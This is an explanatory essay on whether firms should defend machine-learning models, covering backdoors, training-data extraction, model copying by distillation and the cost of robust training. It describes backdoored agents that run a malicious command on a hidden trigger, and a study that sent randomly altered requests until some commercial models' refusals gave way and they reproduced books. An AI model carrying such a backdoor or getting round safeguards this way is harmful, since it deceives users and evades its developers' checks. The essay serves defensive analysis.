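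A firm can take precautions against backdoors without first finding out whether its model has one, which TrojAI found difficult even for specialists. Hu and colleagues suggest controlling what an agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment and requiring a person to approve risky commands.

### Why a backdoor could stay hidden

Attackers may have better options than poisoning. Someone who plants poisoned text on the web has to wait months for a developer to collect it, train a model and release it, and can't test the attack on the finished model in advance. A phisher finds out within hours whether a page works. Criminals who want quick money have little reason to choose poisoning, though an intelligence agency might be more patient.

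But a successful backdoor would also be unusually hard to notice. An altered phishing page has to reach its target, and investigators can find it in the logs, while an untriggered backdoor leaves no such trace. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and almost never ran the malicious command without the trigger. An attacker could use a backdoor only for one valuable target.

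Even a victim who noticed the attack might not identify the cause. If an agent downloaded malware, investigators would probably suspect that the agent had made a mistake or had just read a malicious instruction. To trace the command to the training data, they would need access to documents that another company had collected months or years earlier. If the trigger was an ordinary file path, nothing in the user's request would look suspicious.

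This affects how much we can learn from the absence of known cases. Suppose attackers had successfully used ten backdoors. If each attack had a 30% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 3% chance that we had heard of none. If each had a 2% chance, that figure would be about 82%. We don't know the rate of discovery, but it is almost certainly lower than for evasion, and lower still for backdoors that nobody has triggered yet.

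The lack of cases is better evidence against frequent use of backdoors than against their existence, because each use gives the victim another chance to notice the pattern. A firm can therefore be fairly confident that criminals are not routinely profiting from backdoors, but much less confident that no model it uses contains one.

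## Do attackers extract training data or copy models?

AI companies report that rivals copy their models with millions of queries. Researchers have demonstrated several ways to steal training data through a model, but there is little sign that criminals use them.

### Reconstructing a typical member of a class

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion, using a model that recommends a dose of the blood thinner warfarin from a patient's genes and medical details. An attacker who knows a patient's dose and basic details can try each possible version of a gene, see what dose the model recommends, and choose the version that fits best. This doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the training data, because if a gene strongly affects the dose, an accurate model lets people infer that gene even for patients who were never in the study.

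Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart extended the idea to face recognition in 2015. Their attacker has only a person's name and access to a model that returns confidence scores. The attacker starts with a blank image and makes small changes to the pixels, much as in evasion, but to raise the model's confidence score for that name. The attacker also smooths away specks that no face would have, and stops when the score no longer rises.

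The result can be a recognisable face, but it is a composite of the features the model associates with the name. It reveals something about an individual only because each class in a face-recognition model is one person. The same procedure on a model that sorts invoices would produce a typical fraudulent invoice, which reveals little about any particular customer. Owners can also make the attack harder by withholding the scores. Raff and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition service could return only "match" or "no match".

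### Testing for a single record

The simplest form of membership inference compares the model's error or confidence on a record with a threshold, but this can easily give the wrong answer. A textbook case of a disease gets a high confidence score whether or not the model was trained on it, so a better attacker trains comparison models without the record. If the target model gives the correct diagnosis a confidence of 0.99 and the comparison models average 0.98, the attacker has learned almost nothing. A score of 0.90 against an average of 0.30 is much stronger evidence that the record was in the training data.

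Even a good test for whether someone's record was in the training data can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 people, ten of whom were in the data. The test catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 100 people. Only about 7% of the people it flags were in the data. The attacker also needs each person's record before starting, and a stolen medical record is usually more useful than knowing that a hospital trained a model on it.

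### Repeating memorised text

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Training raises the probability of each token that came next in the training text, so a model trained many times on the same passage can predict every token in it with near certainty. Someone who supplies the opening words may then get the model to produce the rest. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research found memorisation increases with model size and with repetition in the training data.

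The probability of an exact passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the model produces the whole passage about 61% of the time. If each has a probability of 0.5, which is already quite predictable, the model produces it less than once in a quadrillion attempts. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, before calling it memorisation, as Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*.

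In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set a stricter minimum of 100 words. They gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked for an exact continuation, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many randomly altered versions of the request until one got past the safeguards. The table shows the best results for the first Harry Potter book.

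| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Harry Potter is a favourable case for extraction. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an earlier study found another model had memorised, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025, on models that the companies have since replaced. But these were commercial products with safeguards, and part of the method still worked on some of them in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies.

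### Why thieves prefer databases

None of the nine hostile cases in the ATLAS catalogue is an inversion or membership attack, nor is any of the eight cases that Raff and colleagues examined. There is little public evidence that criminals extract personal data in these ways.

Lack of access can't fully explain this. In Grosse and colleagues' 2023 survey, outsiders could send inputs and see outputs in more than a third of projects, which is enough for membership inference. A better explanation is that stealing a database takes less effort than attacking the model and yields more valuable data. Raff and colleagues report that a badly configured server at Clearview AI exposed the company's training data and code to anyone who found it. An intruder could have taken the data itself, whereas model inversion would have produced approximate faces one at a time.

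Criminals also have little to gain from extracting training text. Anyone who wants to read Harry Potter for free can borrow it from a library. Private text that is available nowhere else would be worth more, but an attacker has to guess what to ask the model for and has no original to check the output against.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence, though. A membership attack looks like ordinary use of the model, and no money goes missing. The people whose data leaked would bear most of the harm and would have no way to find out.

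### Extraction as evidence in court

Memorised text has mattered most in copyright disputes, where the person extracting it may be a researcher or a claimant. In two American cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, judges found that training a language model can be fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted a lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the claimants' books. A German court, however, found in a case brought by the music-rights organisation GEMA against OpenAI that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

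A company can therefore face a legal claim over extraction without being attacked. The claim depends on how much text the model has memorised and how easily that text can be extracted, but researchers disagree about how to measure this.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can make commercial models reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper considers that figure invalid. The researchers gave each model detailed summaries of short excerpts, generated 100 versions of every excerpt, and counted any run of five words that appeared anywhere in the book. A book with 300 excerpts would get 30,000 attempts, totaling about 100 times the book's length. Many five-word phrases would match by chance, and the summaries may have leaked others.

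Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also found that fine-tuning on synthetic text did not have a comparable effect. This suggests that leaked phrases are not the whole explanation, but it does not show how much of the 85–90% to discount. Cooper co-led the study by Ahmed and colleagues, which uses a competing measure, but the objection about short matches is sound. It matters in practice because current and prospective claimants have asked Cooper about citing the paper in court.

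### Does differential privacy solve the problem?

Raff and colleagues call attacks on training data "solvable" because of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a result. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

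P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A small ε means the procedure would produce nearly the same models with or without the record. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence during training and adding random noise. They often also allow a tiny probability that the limit fails.

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. Suppose an attacker is initially 50% confident that a record was in the data. With ε = 0.1, no attack can raise that confidence above 52%. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 8, a value researchers often use for neural networks, it is 99.97%. Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit, but at ε = 8 the guarantee alone provides very little protection.

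Developers accept large values because noise reduces accuracy, especially on rare cases. If only five patients in a dataset have a disease, noise that hides any one of them also obscures much of what the model could learn from all five. Raff and colleagues suggest merging rare categories into a single "other" category, but admit this can make the model less useful. When Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues added enough noise to the warfarin model to stop inversion, their simulations showed a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death for patients.

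Raff and colleagues describe differential privacy as easy to add to a service and cite its use by the US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft. But the cited Google and Microsoft projects collected usage statistics from people's devices, and it is much easier to hide one person in a count than in a model that has to be right about unusual individuals. Noise added to a service's answers also protects less with each query. In the simplest calculation, 1,000 answers with ε = 0.01 each add up to ε = 10. Adding noise during training avoids this, but the developer has to retrain the model.

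The guarantee is also a poor fit for famous books, because it covers one record and a popular book may appear in the training data many times. If there are ten copies, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each record weakens to ε = 10 for the book. A developer can remove duplicates, but has to find them first, including every long quotation.

Differential privacy can solve the problem of training data extraction for a firm that has many similar records and can tolerate some extra errors. A firm that needs accuracy on rare cases has to choose between privacy and usefulness. Differential privacy does little to stop anyone from copying a model, since it is designed to preserve the general patterns that a copier wants.

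### How to copy a model

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways to judge a copied model. Accuracy is how often the copy is right, fidelity is how often it agrees with the original, and transferability is how often adversarial examples that fool the copy also fool the original. If the original mistakes a wolf for a dog, a copy that makes the same mistake has higher fidelity but lower accuracy. A business rival wants accuracy, while an attacker who plans to practise evasion on the copy needs transferability.

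Raff and colleagues argued in 2023 that copying a model was rarely worthwhile. A copy is at best as good as the original, so the copier is always behind. Building a model independently may cost about the same without the legal risk. They noted that volunteers had reproduced much of the capability of an OpenAI language model and released the result for free. In one experiment, researchers copied a translation service for one pair of languages, but such services handle more than 100 languages, and copying every pair would mean repeating the attack over 5,000 times.

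### The campaigns of 2026

AI companies now say that others are copying their models on a scale not considered in this argument. The method is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the accusations are about distillation without permission, through accounts that break the provider's terms.

Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they mainly sought answers about coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic later attributed far more traffic to Alibaba, over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September,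 which Johnson (2026) covers in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

| Accused | Accuser | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, September | Over 151 million exchanges |
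| People working for Moonshot AI | OpenAI, September | A "core cluster" of activity that involved 15,000 suspicious users |

In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named these four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

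China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In July, before the agencies published their accusations, a White House official had said that Moonshot drew on Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to build a leading model, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

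### How good is the evidence?

The evidence varies a lot between accusations, and Anthropic's February account is the most specific. Anthropic says that technical data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted MiniMax's product plans. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, competes with the accused companies, and used the same post to argue for restrictions on selling chips to China. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming people linked to Moonshot.

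The agencies' advisory appears to contain an error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI lets anyone download that model.

Xia's argument about dates is a good reply to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable for a final round of training, which can take days. The traffic that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax suggests that a company can switch to a new source quickly.

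Large-scale copying probably took place, since two competing companies reported it separately and the accused side's main defence is partly that the practice is normal. How much the copying contributed to the Chinese models is much less clear. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, so distillation seems unlikely to be the core of its strategy unless it collected far more elsewhere.

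### Was it wrong to say that copying doesn't pay?

The campaigns undermine Raff and colleagues' argument as it applies to companies that sell access to leading models. A rival can copy only the abilities it lacks, from several models, and combine them with its own training, so its model need not be worse than every model it copied from. Even with a slightly worse model, it can make money by charging less. A lawsuit is also less of a threat when the copier is in another country.

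Copying a leading model is also cheap compared with developing one. If an exchange costs five cents, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax would cost $650,000, and the 151 million attributed to Alibaba would cost about $7.6 million. Some of that money would go to the model's owner, which reduces the loss. But the agencies say that the companies buy subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers, and heavy users of a flat-rate subscription can cost the provider more than they pay.

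Raff and colleagues' conclusion still looks right for the average firm. A model that predicts one retailer's sales or sorts its invoices is of little use to anyone else, and no rival would send it millions of queries to copy it. Academic research gives little guidance about which other firms should worry. Oliynyk and colleagues collected 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour. Of these, 47 target image classifiers, and only a few of those include explicit assumptions about the attacker.

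The companies with the most to lose are not neglecting the problem. Anthropic says it has built systems to detect copying, tightened checks on new accounts and shared information with other laboratories. Even so, the later campaign it attributed to Alibaba was about nine times as large as the three earlier ones combined, though better detection may explain part of the increase. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, but a legitimate customer mistaken for a copier would then unknowingly pay for worse answers.

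## Do the defences repay their cost?

Like altered answers, robust training makes a service worse for honest customers, because it lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues built a simple cost model to work out when robust training is worthwhile.

### Fewer successful attacks, more ordinary errors

Suppose an ordinary model is right 95% of the time, a robust version is right 90% of the time, and 1% of inputs are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack beats the ordinary model. They also assume that attacks beat the robust model only as often as it makes mistakes anyway, which is 10% of the time here. For 100,000 inputs, the results are:

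| | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 99,000 ordinary inputs | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Successes among the 1,000 attacks | 1,000 | 100 |

The robust model prevents 900 successful attacks but makes 4,950 more ordinary errors, so it is worth having only if a successful attack costs more than 5.5 times as much as an ordinary error. If only 0.1% of inputs are attacks, it prevents 90 successful attacks and makes 4,995 more errors, so an attack has to cost about 56 times as much.

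To state this generally, let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. The expected cost per prediction is then

ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a × p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a × p(1 − A + z)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the saving from robustness. It has to cover the extra cost of robust training, which we can divide by the number of predictions and call d. So robustness pays when

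c_a × p × (A − z) > c_n × (1 − p) × z + d.

The left side is the saving from stopping attacks, and the right side is the cost of the extra errors and the training. If both kinds of error cost the same and training is free, the condition simplifies to p × A > z. With A at 95% and p at 1%, the defence is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be right more than 94.05% of the time.

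Readers can check this against the paper's first equation, but the second leaves out a z and the third has a minus sign where there should be a plus. The first equation implies that, for a given z, the saving grows with A, because a more accurate robust model stops more attacks. Raff and colleagues write the opposite, that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, and conclude that the models with the most to gain would end up too inaccurate to be effective.

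### How the assumptions affect the answer

Two of the assumptions make robust models look better than they are. One is that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If only 33% succeed, the highest rate for attackers with partial knowledge in the evaluation mentioned earlier, the robust model in the first example cuts the success rate to 10% from 33% rather than from 100%. For the robust model to be worth using, an attack then has to cost about 22 times as much as an ordinary error, up from 5.5.

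The formula also assumes that a robust model makes nearly all attacks fail, but such a model has no special resistance to crude ones such as an animated photograph. The p in the formula should therefore count only the attacks that robust training can stop. If 1% of inputs are hostile, but only one in 20 of these uses a small computed change, the break-even ratio is about 110. This correction matters a lot because there is so little evidence that criminals use computed attacks.

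Raff and colleagues also treat p as fixed, although attackers respond to defences. The firm saves more than the formula gives if a robust model discourages people from attacking at all, and less if attackers switch to another way in. The attack rate on an ordinary model can also rise once somebody finds a method that works and shares it, as users of a spam and abuse filter did in one of the cases Grosse and colleagues collected.

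### How much accuracy does a firm lose?

Papers that present a robust model usually report its accuracy but not that of an equivalent ordinary model, so a firm cannot tell how much accuracy it would lose by choosing the robust one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the accuracy of 184 robust image classifiers with that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

The table shows Bunzel's averages on three standard image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures of 10 and 100 kinds of thing, and ImageNet contains larger photographs of 1,000 kinds. "Accuracy under attack" is the share of images that the robust model still classifies correctly after a standard set of four strong attacks. The last two columns apply the cost formula to these averages, assuming that 1% of inputs are attacks and that training costs nothing. They show how many times as costly as an ordinary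 error a successful attack must be, first under Raff and colleagues' assumption about robust models and then with the measured accuracy under attack.

| Images and limit on the attacker | Accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy under attack | Break-even ratio, as assumed | Break-even ratio, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 3.5 | 76% | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel | 7.6 | 53% | 8.6 | 14 |
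| ImageNet, limit on each pixel | 8.5 | 47% | 12 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100, limit on each pixel | 17.5 | 32% | 26 | 54 |

The average robust ImageNet model gets more than half of the attacked images wrong. Even if 1% of a firm's inputs were computed attacks, each successful attack would have to cost about 18 times as much as an ordinary mistake to justify using such a model. At 0.1%, all the ratios would be about ten times as high.

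These averages include many older models, and the best ones do better. When an attack can change each pixel only by a limited amount, the most robust CIFAR-10 model is right 93.6% of the time on ordinary images and 75.3% of the time under attack. The newest model dates from 2024, so the figures may not reflect recent progress. Bunzel also had to use a similar design instead of an identical one for about half of the comparisons. Among the exact matches, the average loss ranges from 4 to 14 points.

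More computing power raises accuracy under attack, but perhaps only up to a limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.7% on CIFAR-10, then a record, and estimated that some altered images would always fool the models. People shown the images that had fooled the best model also got many of them wrong. Some alterations had evidently changed what the picture seemed to show, so a perfect score may not be a sensible target.

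### How much more does training cost?

Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. Recent measurements are much lower. For each batch of examples, ordinary training needs one forward pass through the model to get its answers and one backward pass to work out how to adjust its parameters. The standard robust method first spends about ten rounds computing an attack on the batch, so it needs 11 passes in each direction, according to *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026).

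The difference in elapsed time can be smaller still. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, trained small image models on a single graphics processor. Robust training took 19 minutes instead of three on CIFAR-10, and 230 minutes instead of 65 on a reduced version of ImageNet. Across three image datasets, it took 3.6 to 5.8 times as long.

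The multiplier greatly affects d. Suppose ordinary training costs $100,000 and the model makes 100 million predictions before the firm replaces it. If robust training costs six times as much, it adds half a cent to the cost of each prediction. If it costs 1,000 times as much, it adds about a dollar, which would be hard to justify for most products. A firm that retrains every quarter pays the extra cost four times a year. At the lower multiplier, though, lost accuracy is likely to be the larger cost for a busy service. If an ordinary error costs $1, a loss of five percentage points costs about five cents per prediction, ten times the extra training cost.

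Many fast methods of robust training compute the attack in one step instead of ten, which cuts the work to two forward and two backward passes through the network. However, the resulting model can learn to resist only that one-step attack. In one of Teymourian and colleagues' tests, a model trained this way classified 70% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 0.01% under a ten-step attack. A firm that tested the model only with the attack used in training would wrongly conclude that it was robust.

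Teymourian and colleagues' own fast method varies the step size to prevent this. On CIFAR-10 it was 44% accurate under strong attack, close to the 46% for standard robust training. The gap was wider on images of human tissue, 36% compared with 51%, but seven other fast methods scored below 2% there. Those methods may need retuning for each new kind of data, which would use up some of the time they save.

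Asante and colleagues instead compute attacks only for the 20–30% of examples where the model's answers seem least stable. This halved the training time on the reduced ImageNet, and the models were slightly more accurate than those from standard robust training, whether or not they were attacked. It isn't clear that the gain would carry over to well-trained models, because Asante and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 model reached 83% accuracy, whereas Teymourian and colleagues got 93% from the same design.

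Cost is a more serious obstacle for large models. *Generalist++* (2025) notes that computing costs still limit the use of robust training on large datasets, and its ImageNet experiments used three attack steps instead of ten to save time. But the computing needed may grow more slowly than the models do. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on a family of text classifiers and estimated that the computing needed to bring attack success below 10% grows with model scale to the power of 0.60. At that rate, a model ten times as large would need about four times as much computing, though the data are consistent with anything from 2.6 to six times. Canale also reports that in the study that supplied the data, attacks gained more from extra computing than robust training did.

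A firm that accepts all these costs may still not get lasting protection, because published defences have often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### Measures outside the model

Raff and colleagues prefer measures that make attacks rarer or less damaging without making the model less accurate. One such measure is to restrict who can use the model, for instance by requiring a credit card or an access key. They argue that this helps if getting past the barrier is harder or riskier than attacking the model itself.

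The cost model shows why this can be better value than robustness. The table gives the costs for the earlier example of a firm with 100,000 inputs and 1,000 attacks, if an ordinary error costs $1 and a successful attack costs $10. In the third row, registration keeps out half of the attackers. The table leaves out the price of the measures themselves.

| Choice | Ordinary errors | Successful attacks | Total |
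|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | $4,950 | $10,000 | $14,950 |
| Robust model | $9,900 | $1,000 | $10,900 |
| Ordinary model with registration | $4,950 | $5,000 | $9,950 |
| Robust model with registration | $9,900 | $500 | $10,400 |

Switching to the robust model saves the firm money if it does nothing else. But a cheap measure can make an expensive one not worth adopting. Once the firm has introduced registration, switching to the robust model would cost it $450 even if training were free.

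If registration also drove away 2% of legitimate uses, each worth $2 in profit, the firm would lose almost $4,000 of the $5,000 it had saved, and the robust model might be the better choice. Determined attackers can also register. According to Anthropic, those who copied Claude used thousands of accounts.

A firm can also add hand-written rules that apply whatever the model decides. A bank might delay any large transfer to a new recipient, so a fraudster who fools the fraud detector still has to wait. Raff and colleagues suggest accepting voice identification only from a customer's registered phone, so that an attacker with a convincing recording would also need the phone.

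An attack takes time to develop, and frequent retraining may stop it working by replacing the model it was developed against. Raff and colleagues describe quarterly retraining as a slow way to make attacks expire. It should work best against attacks that depend on the details of one model, but even then an attacker may get around it by training several substitute models, as in the Gmail experiment. A crude trick such as a blurred logo doesn't depend on one version of the model, and a phishing page can deceive its victims in far less than three months.

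For training data, Raff and colleagues recommend the cryptographic signatures described earlier. They also suggest having several people label each example, so that one dishonest labeller is easier to outvote or catch. Firms can keep a clean archive offline and work from a copy that contains hidden marks. If somebody steals the copy and trains a model on it, the marks may help the owner prove it. The marks don't prevent theft or protect the people described in the data, for whom differential privacy is the more relevant defence.

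Audits help a firm find out how often attackers target it. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of predictions and looking for customers whose behaviour makes little sense. For example, a customer who appears to live in France but sends a translation service large numbers of sentences in many languages, none of them French, may be copying the model. The firm can investigate before blocking anyone.

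Human review is most useful where one mistake would be very expensive. Suppose 1% of loan applications are attacks, a reviewer costs $5 per application, and review catches 80% of attacks. If a successful attack costs $1,000, reviewing an application saves $8 on average, which is more than the reviewer costs. If a successful attack costs $100, the saving is only 80 cents. A lender could therefore review large loans and let the model handle small ones. People can also review changes to the model. Microsoft let Tay learn from Twitter users without anyone approving the result, and Raff and colleagues argue that checking the incoming data and each update would have cost little compared with the embarrassment.

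The evidence for these measures is mostly reasoning about past cases. Raff and colleagues judged which measures would have helped in their eight cases, but did not test the measures or estimate their cost. They also found that the measures could not solve the Cylance case. Anyone could take the company's antivirus software apart at home, so they concluded that robust methods were among the few workable options.

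They recommend considering robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models other firms build into their own products. Even these organisations should start by listing their models and the plausible attacks on each, then make only the riskiest models robust. Defences designed for one problem can cost less and work better than general robust training. Other companies should at least include robustness in their long-term plans, because if firms improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route for attackers.

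### How much is protection worth in total?

The cost model compares particular defences but doesn't cover how much a firm should spend overall. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a well-known answer that the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. In the cases they studied, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without protection.

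To see where the number comes from, let v be the probability of a successful attack if the firm spends nothing, and L the resulting loss, so the expected loss is vL. Suppose that each extra dollar of spending removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. After spending m dollars, the probability of a successful attack is v × e^(−km), where k measures how effective the spending is. The firm wants to minimise the remaining expected loss plus the spending:

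vL × e^(−km) + m

Spending is optimal when the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar, which gives m = ln(kvL)/k. With u = kvL, the optimal spending as a share of the expected loss is ln(u)/u. This share peaks at 1/e, when u = e.

The 37% is therefore a maximum, not a recommended budget. If security spending is very effective and u is 100, the firm should spend only about 5% of its expected loss, because a small amount removes nearly all the risk. If u is below 1, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the firm should spend nothing. By Gordon and Loeb's reasoning, neglect can thus be rational, but only when the available defences are weak or expensive relative to the expected loss.

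The result depends on several conditions. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) lists two of them: the threat, the vulnerability and the potential loss stay constant, and each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), two mathematicians independently proved that the ceiling holds whenever the breach probability is "log-convex" in spending, which means that no extra dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the one before.

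Defences for machine learning can easily break that condition. The identity checker in the first section expected to lose $60,000 a year, so the rule would limit its spending to about $22,000. Yet it was right to pay $25,000 for a defence that halved the risk, because the defence saved $30,000. The rule assumes that a firm can buy any amount of protection, but the identity checker had to buy the whole defence or none of it. Robust training is also an all-or-nothing purchase for many firms.

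Returns to spending can also rise before they fall. When a fraudster could either fool a bank's face check or bribe its call-centre staff, defending against one route saved the bank nothing until it had defended against the other too. A firm in that position could spend less than 37% of its expected loss and waste all of it, or find that spending more than 37% was worthwhile.

The inputs also change over time. Maryland Smith (2026), the business school where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, still presents 37% as a practical benchmark but advises firms to keep updating their estimates of the probability of attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of their defences. Updating matters more for attacks on machine learning than for a risk like burglary, because nobody has a long record of these attacks from which to estimate their probability.

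### Does this justify doing nothing?

Raff and colleagues' argument supports many firms' decision not to train robust models. It doesn't support doing nothing, because registration, audits, signed data and human review are also responses to the threat. Their conclusion that the average firm can manage without robustness depends partly on the firm using such measures to keep p low.

A firm also needs some of these measures before it can use the argument. Suppose it pays people $30 an hour to check 3,000 random predictions, at two minutes each, and they find no attacks. The check costs $3,000 and, by the rule given earlier, shows that p is probably below 0.1%. If a robust model would cut accuracy from 95% to 90%, the firm can then reject it unless a successful attack would cost more than about 56 times as much as an ordinary error. None of the 21 practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed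 monitored a running model for attacks, so they had no estimate of p to put into the formula.

Some firms need to do even less. For a sales-forecasting model that only employees can reach, a short discussion may be enough to decide that further spending isn't worthwhile.

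## Where can a firm's own calculation go wrong?

The cost formulas in the last section include only the firm's own losses and depend on an estimate of how likely an attack is. A firm can do the arithmetic correctly and still choose badly if most of the loss falls on other people, if the first attack does damage that no later defence can repair, or if a lack of past incidents has led it to underestimate the risk of a rare disaster.

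### Losses that fall on other people

The identity checker in the first section had no financial reason to buy a $25,000 defence, because the banks and their customers would bear $29 million of a $30 million loss. Economists call a cost that one party's decision imposes on others an externality.

Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that security fails at least as often because of bad incentives as because of bad design. Systems are especially likely to fail when the people who guard them are not the people who suffer when they fail. In one of their examples, American banks had to refund customers who disputed a card payment unless the bank could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could generally get away with saying that their cash machines were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. British banks spent more on security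 and suffered more fraud than American banks, even though being able to dismiss complaints should have saved them money. Anderson and Moore attribute this to carelessness among bank staff, who knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

The two banking systems differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that liability made the difference. But liability could plausibly matter for attacks on models as well. Customer complaints are one of the few ways a firm can learn that somebody has fooled its model, and the firm has little reason to investigate them if it loses nothing when criminals cheat its customers.

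Patients have even less influence than bank customers. Hospital directors and insurers choose medical records systems, and their interests in cost control and research don't match patients' interest in privacy. The same people may decide how well to protect a model trained on patients' records, although patients would suffer most from a leak.

Firms that buy a model from a supplier usually can't tell how easy it is to fool. If they could, they would pay less for a vulnerable model, and competition could in principle solve the problem. Anderson and Moore compare the software market to a used-car market in which half the cars are worth $2,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average of $1,500, but nobody would sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to about $1,000. Similarly, a supplier that spends money protecting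 its model can't charge more for it unless customers can check the result.

### Defences also burden other people

If we count everybody's losses from attacks, we also have to count the burden of defences, which can fall on far more people than the defences protect. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, used this argument to defend internet users who ignore security advice. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under a second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if the advice works perfectly. Herley estimated that if users spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times all phishing losses.

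Protecting a model can have the same effect. Suppose a bank has a million customers who each log in 50 times a year. Each year, 1,000 of them lose five hours each because criminals fool the bank's face check. A stricter check that added ten seconds to every login and stopped all the fraud would save the victims 5,000 hours but take up about 139,000 hours of customers' time. The bank would be right to reject it even if it cared about its customers as much as about itself.

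This is a good argument against burdensome defences, but a firm should still look for ones that impose little burden. Gmail's users, for example, don't have to do anything to benefit from the encryption that Google added to its file classifier.

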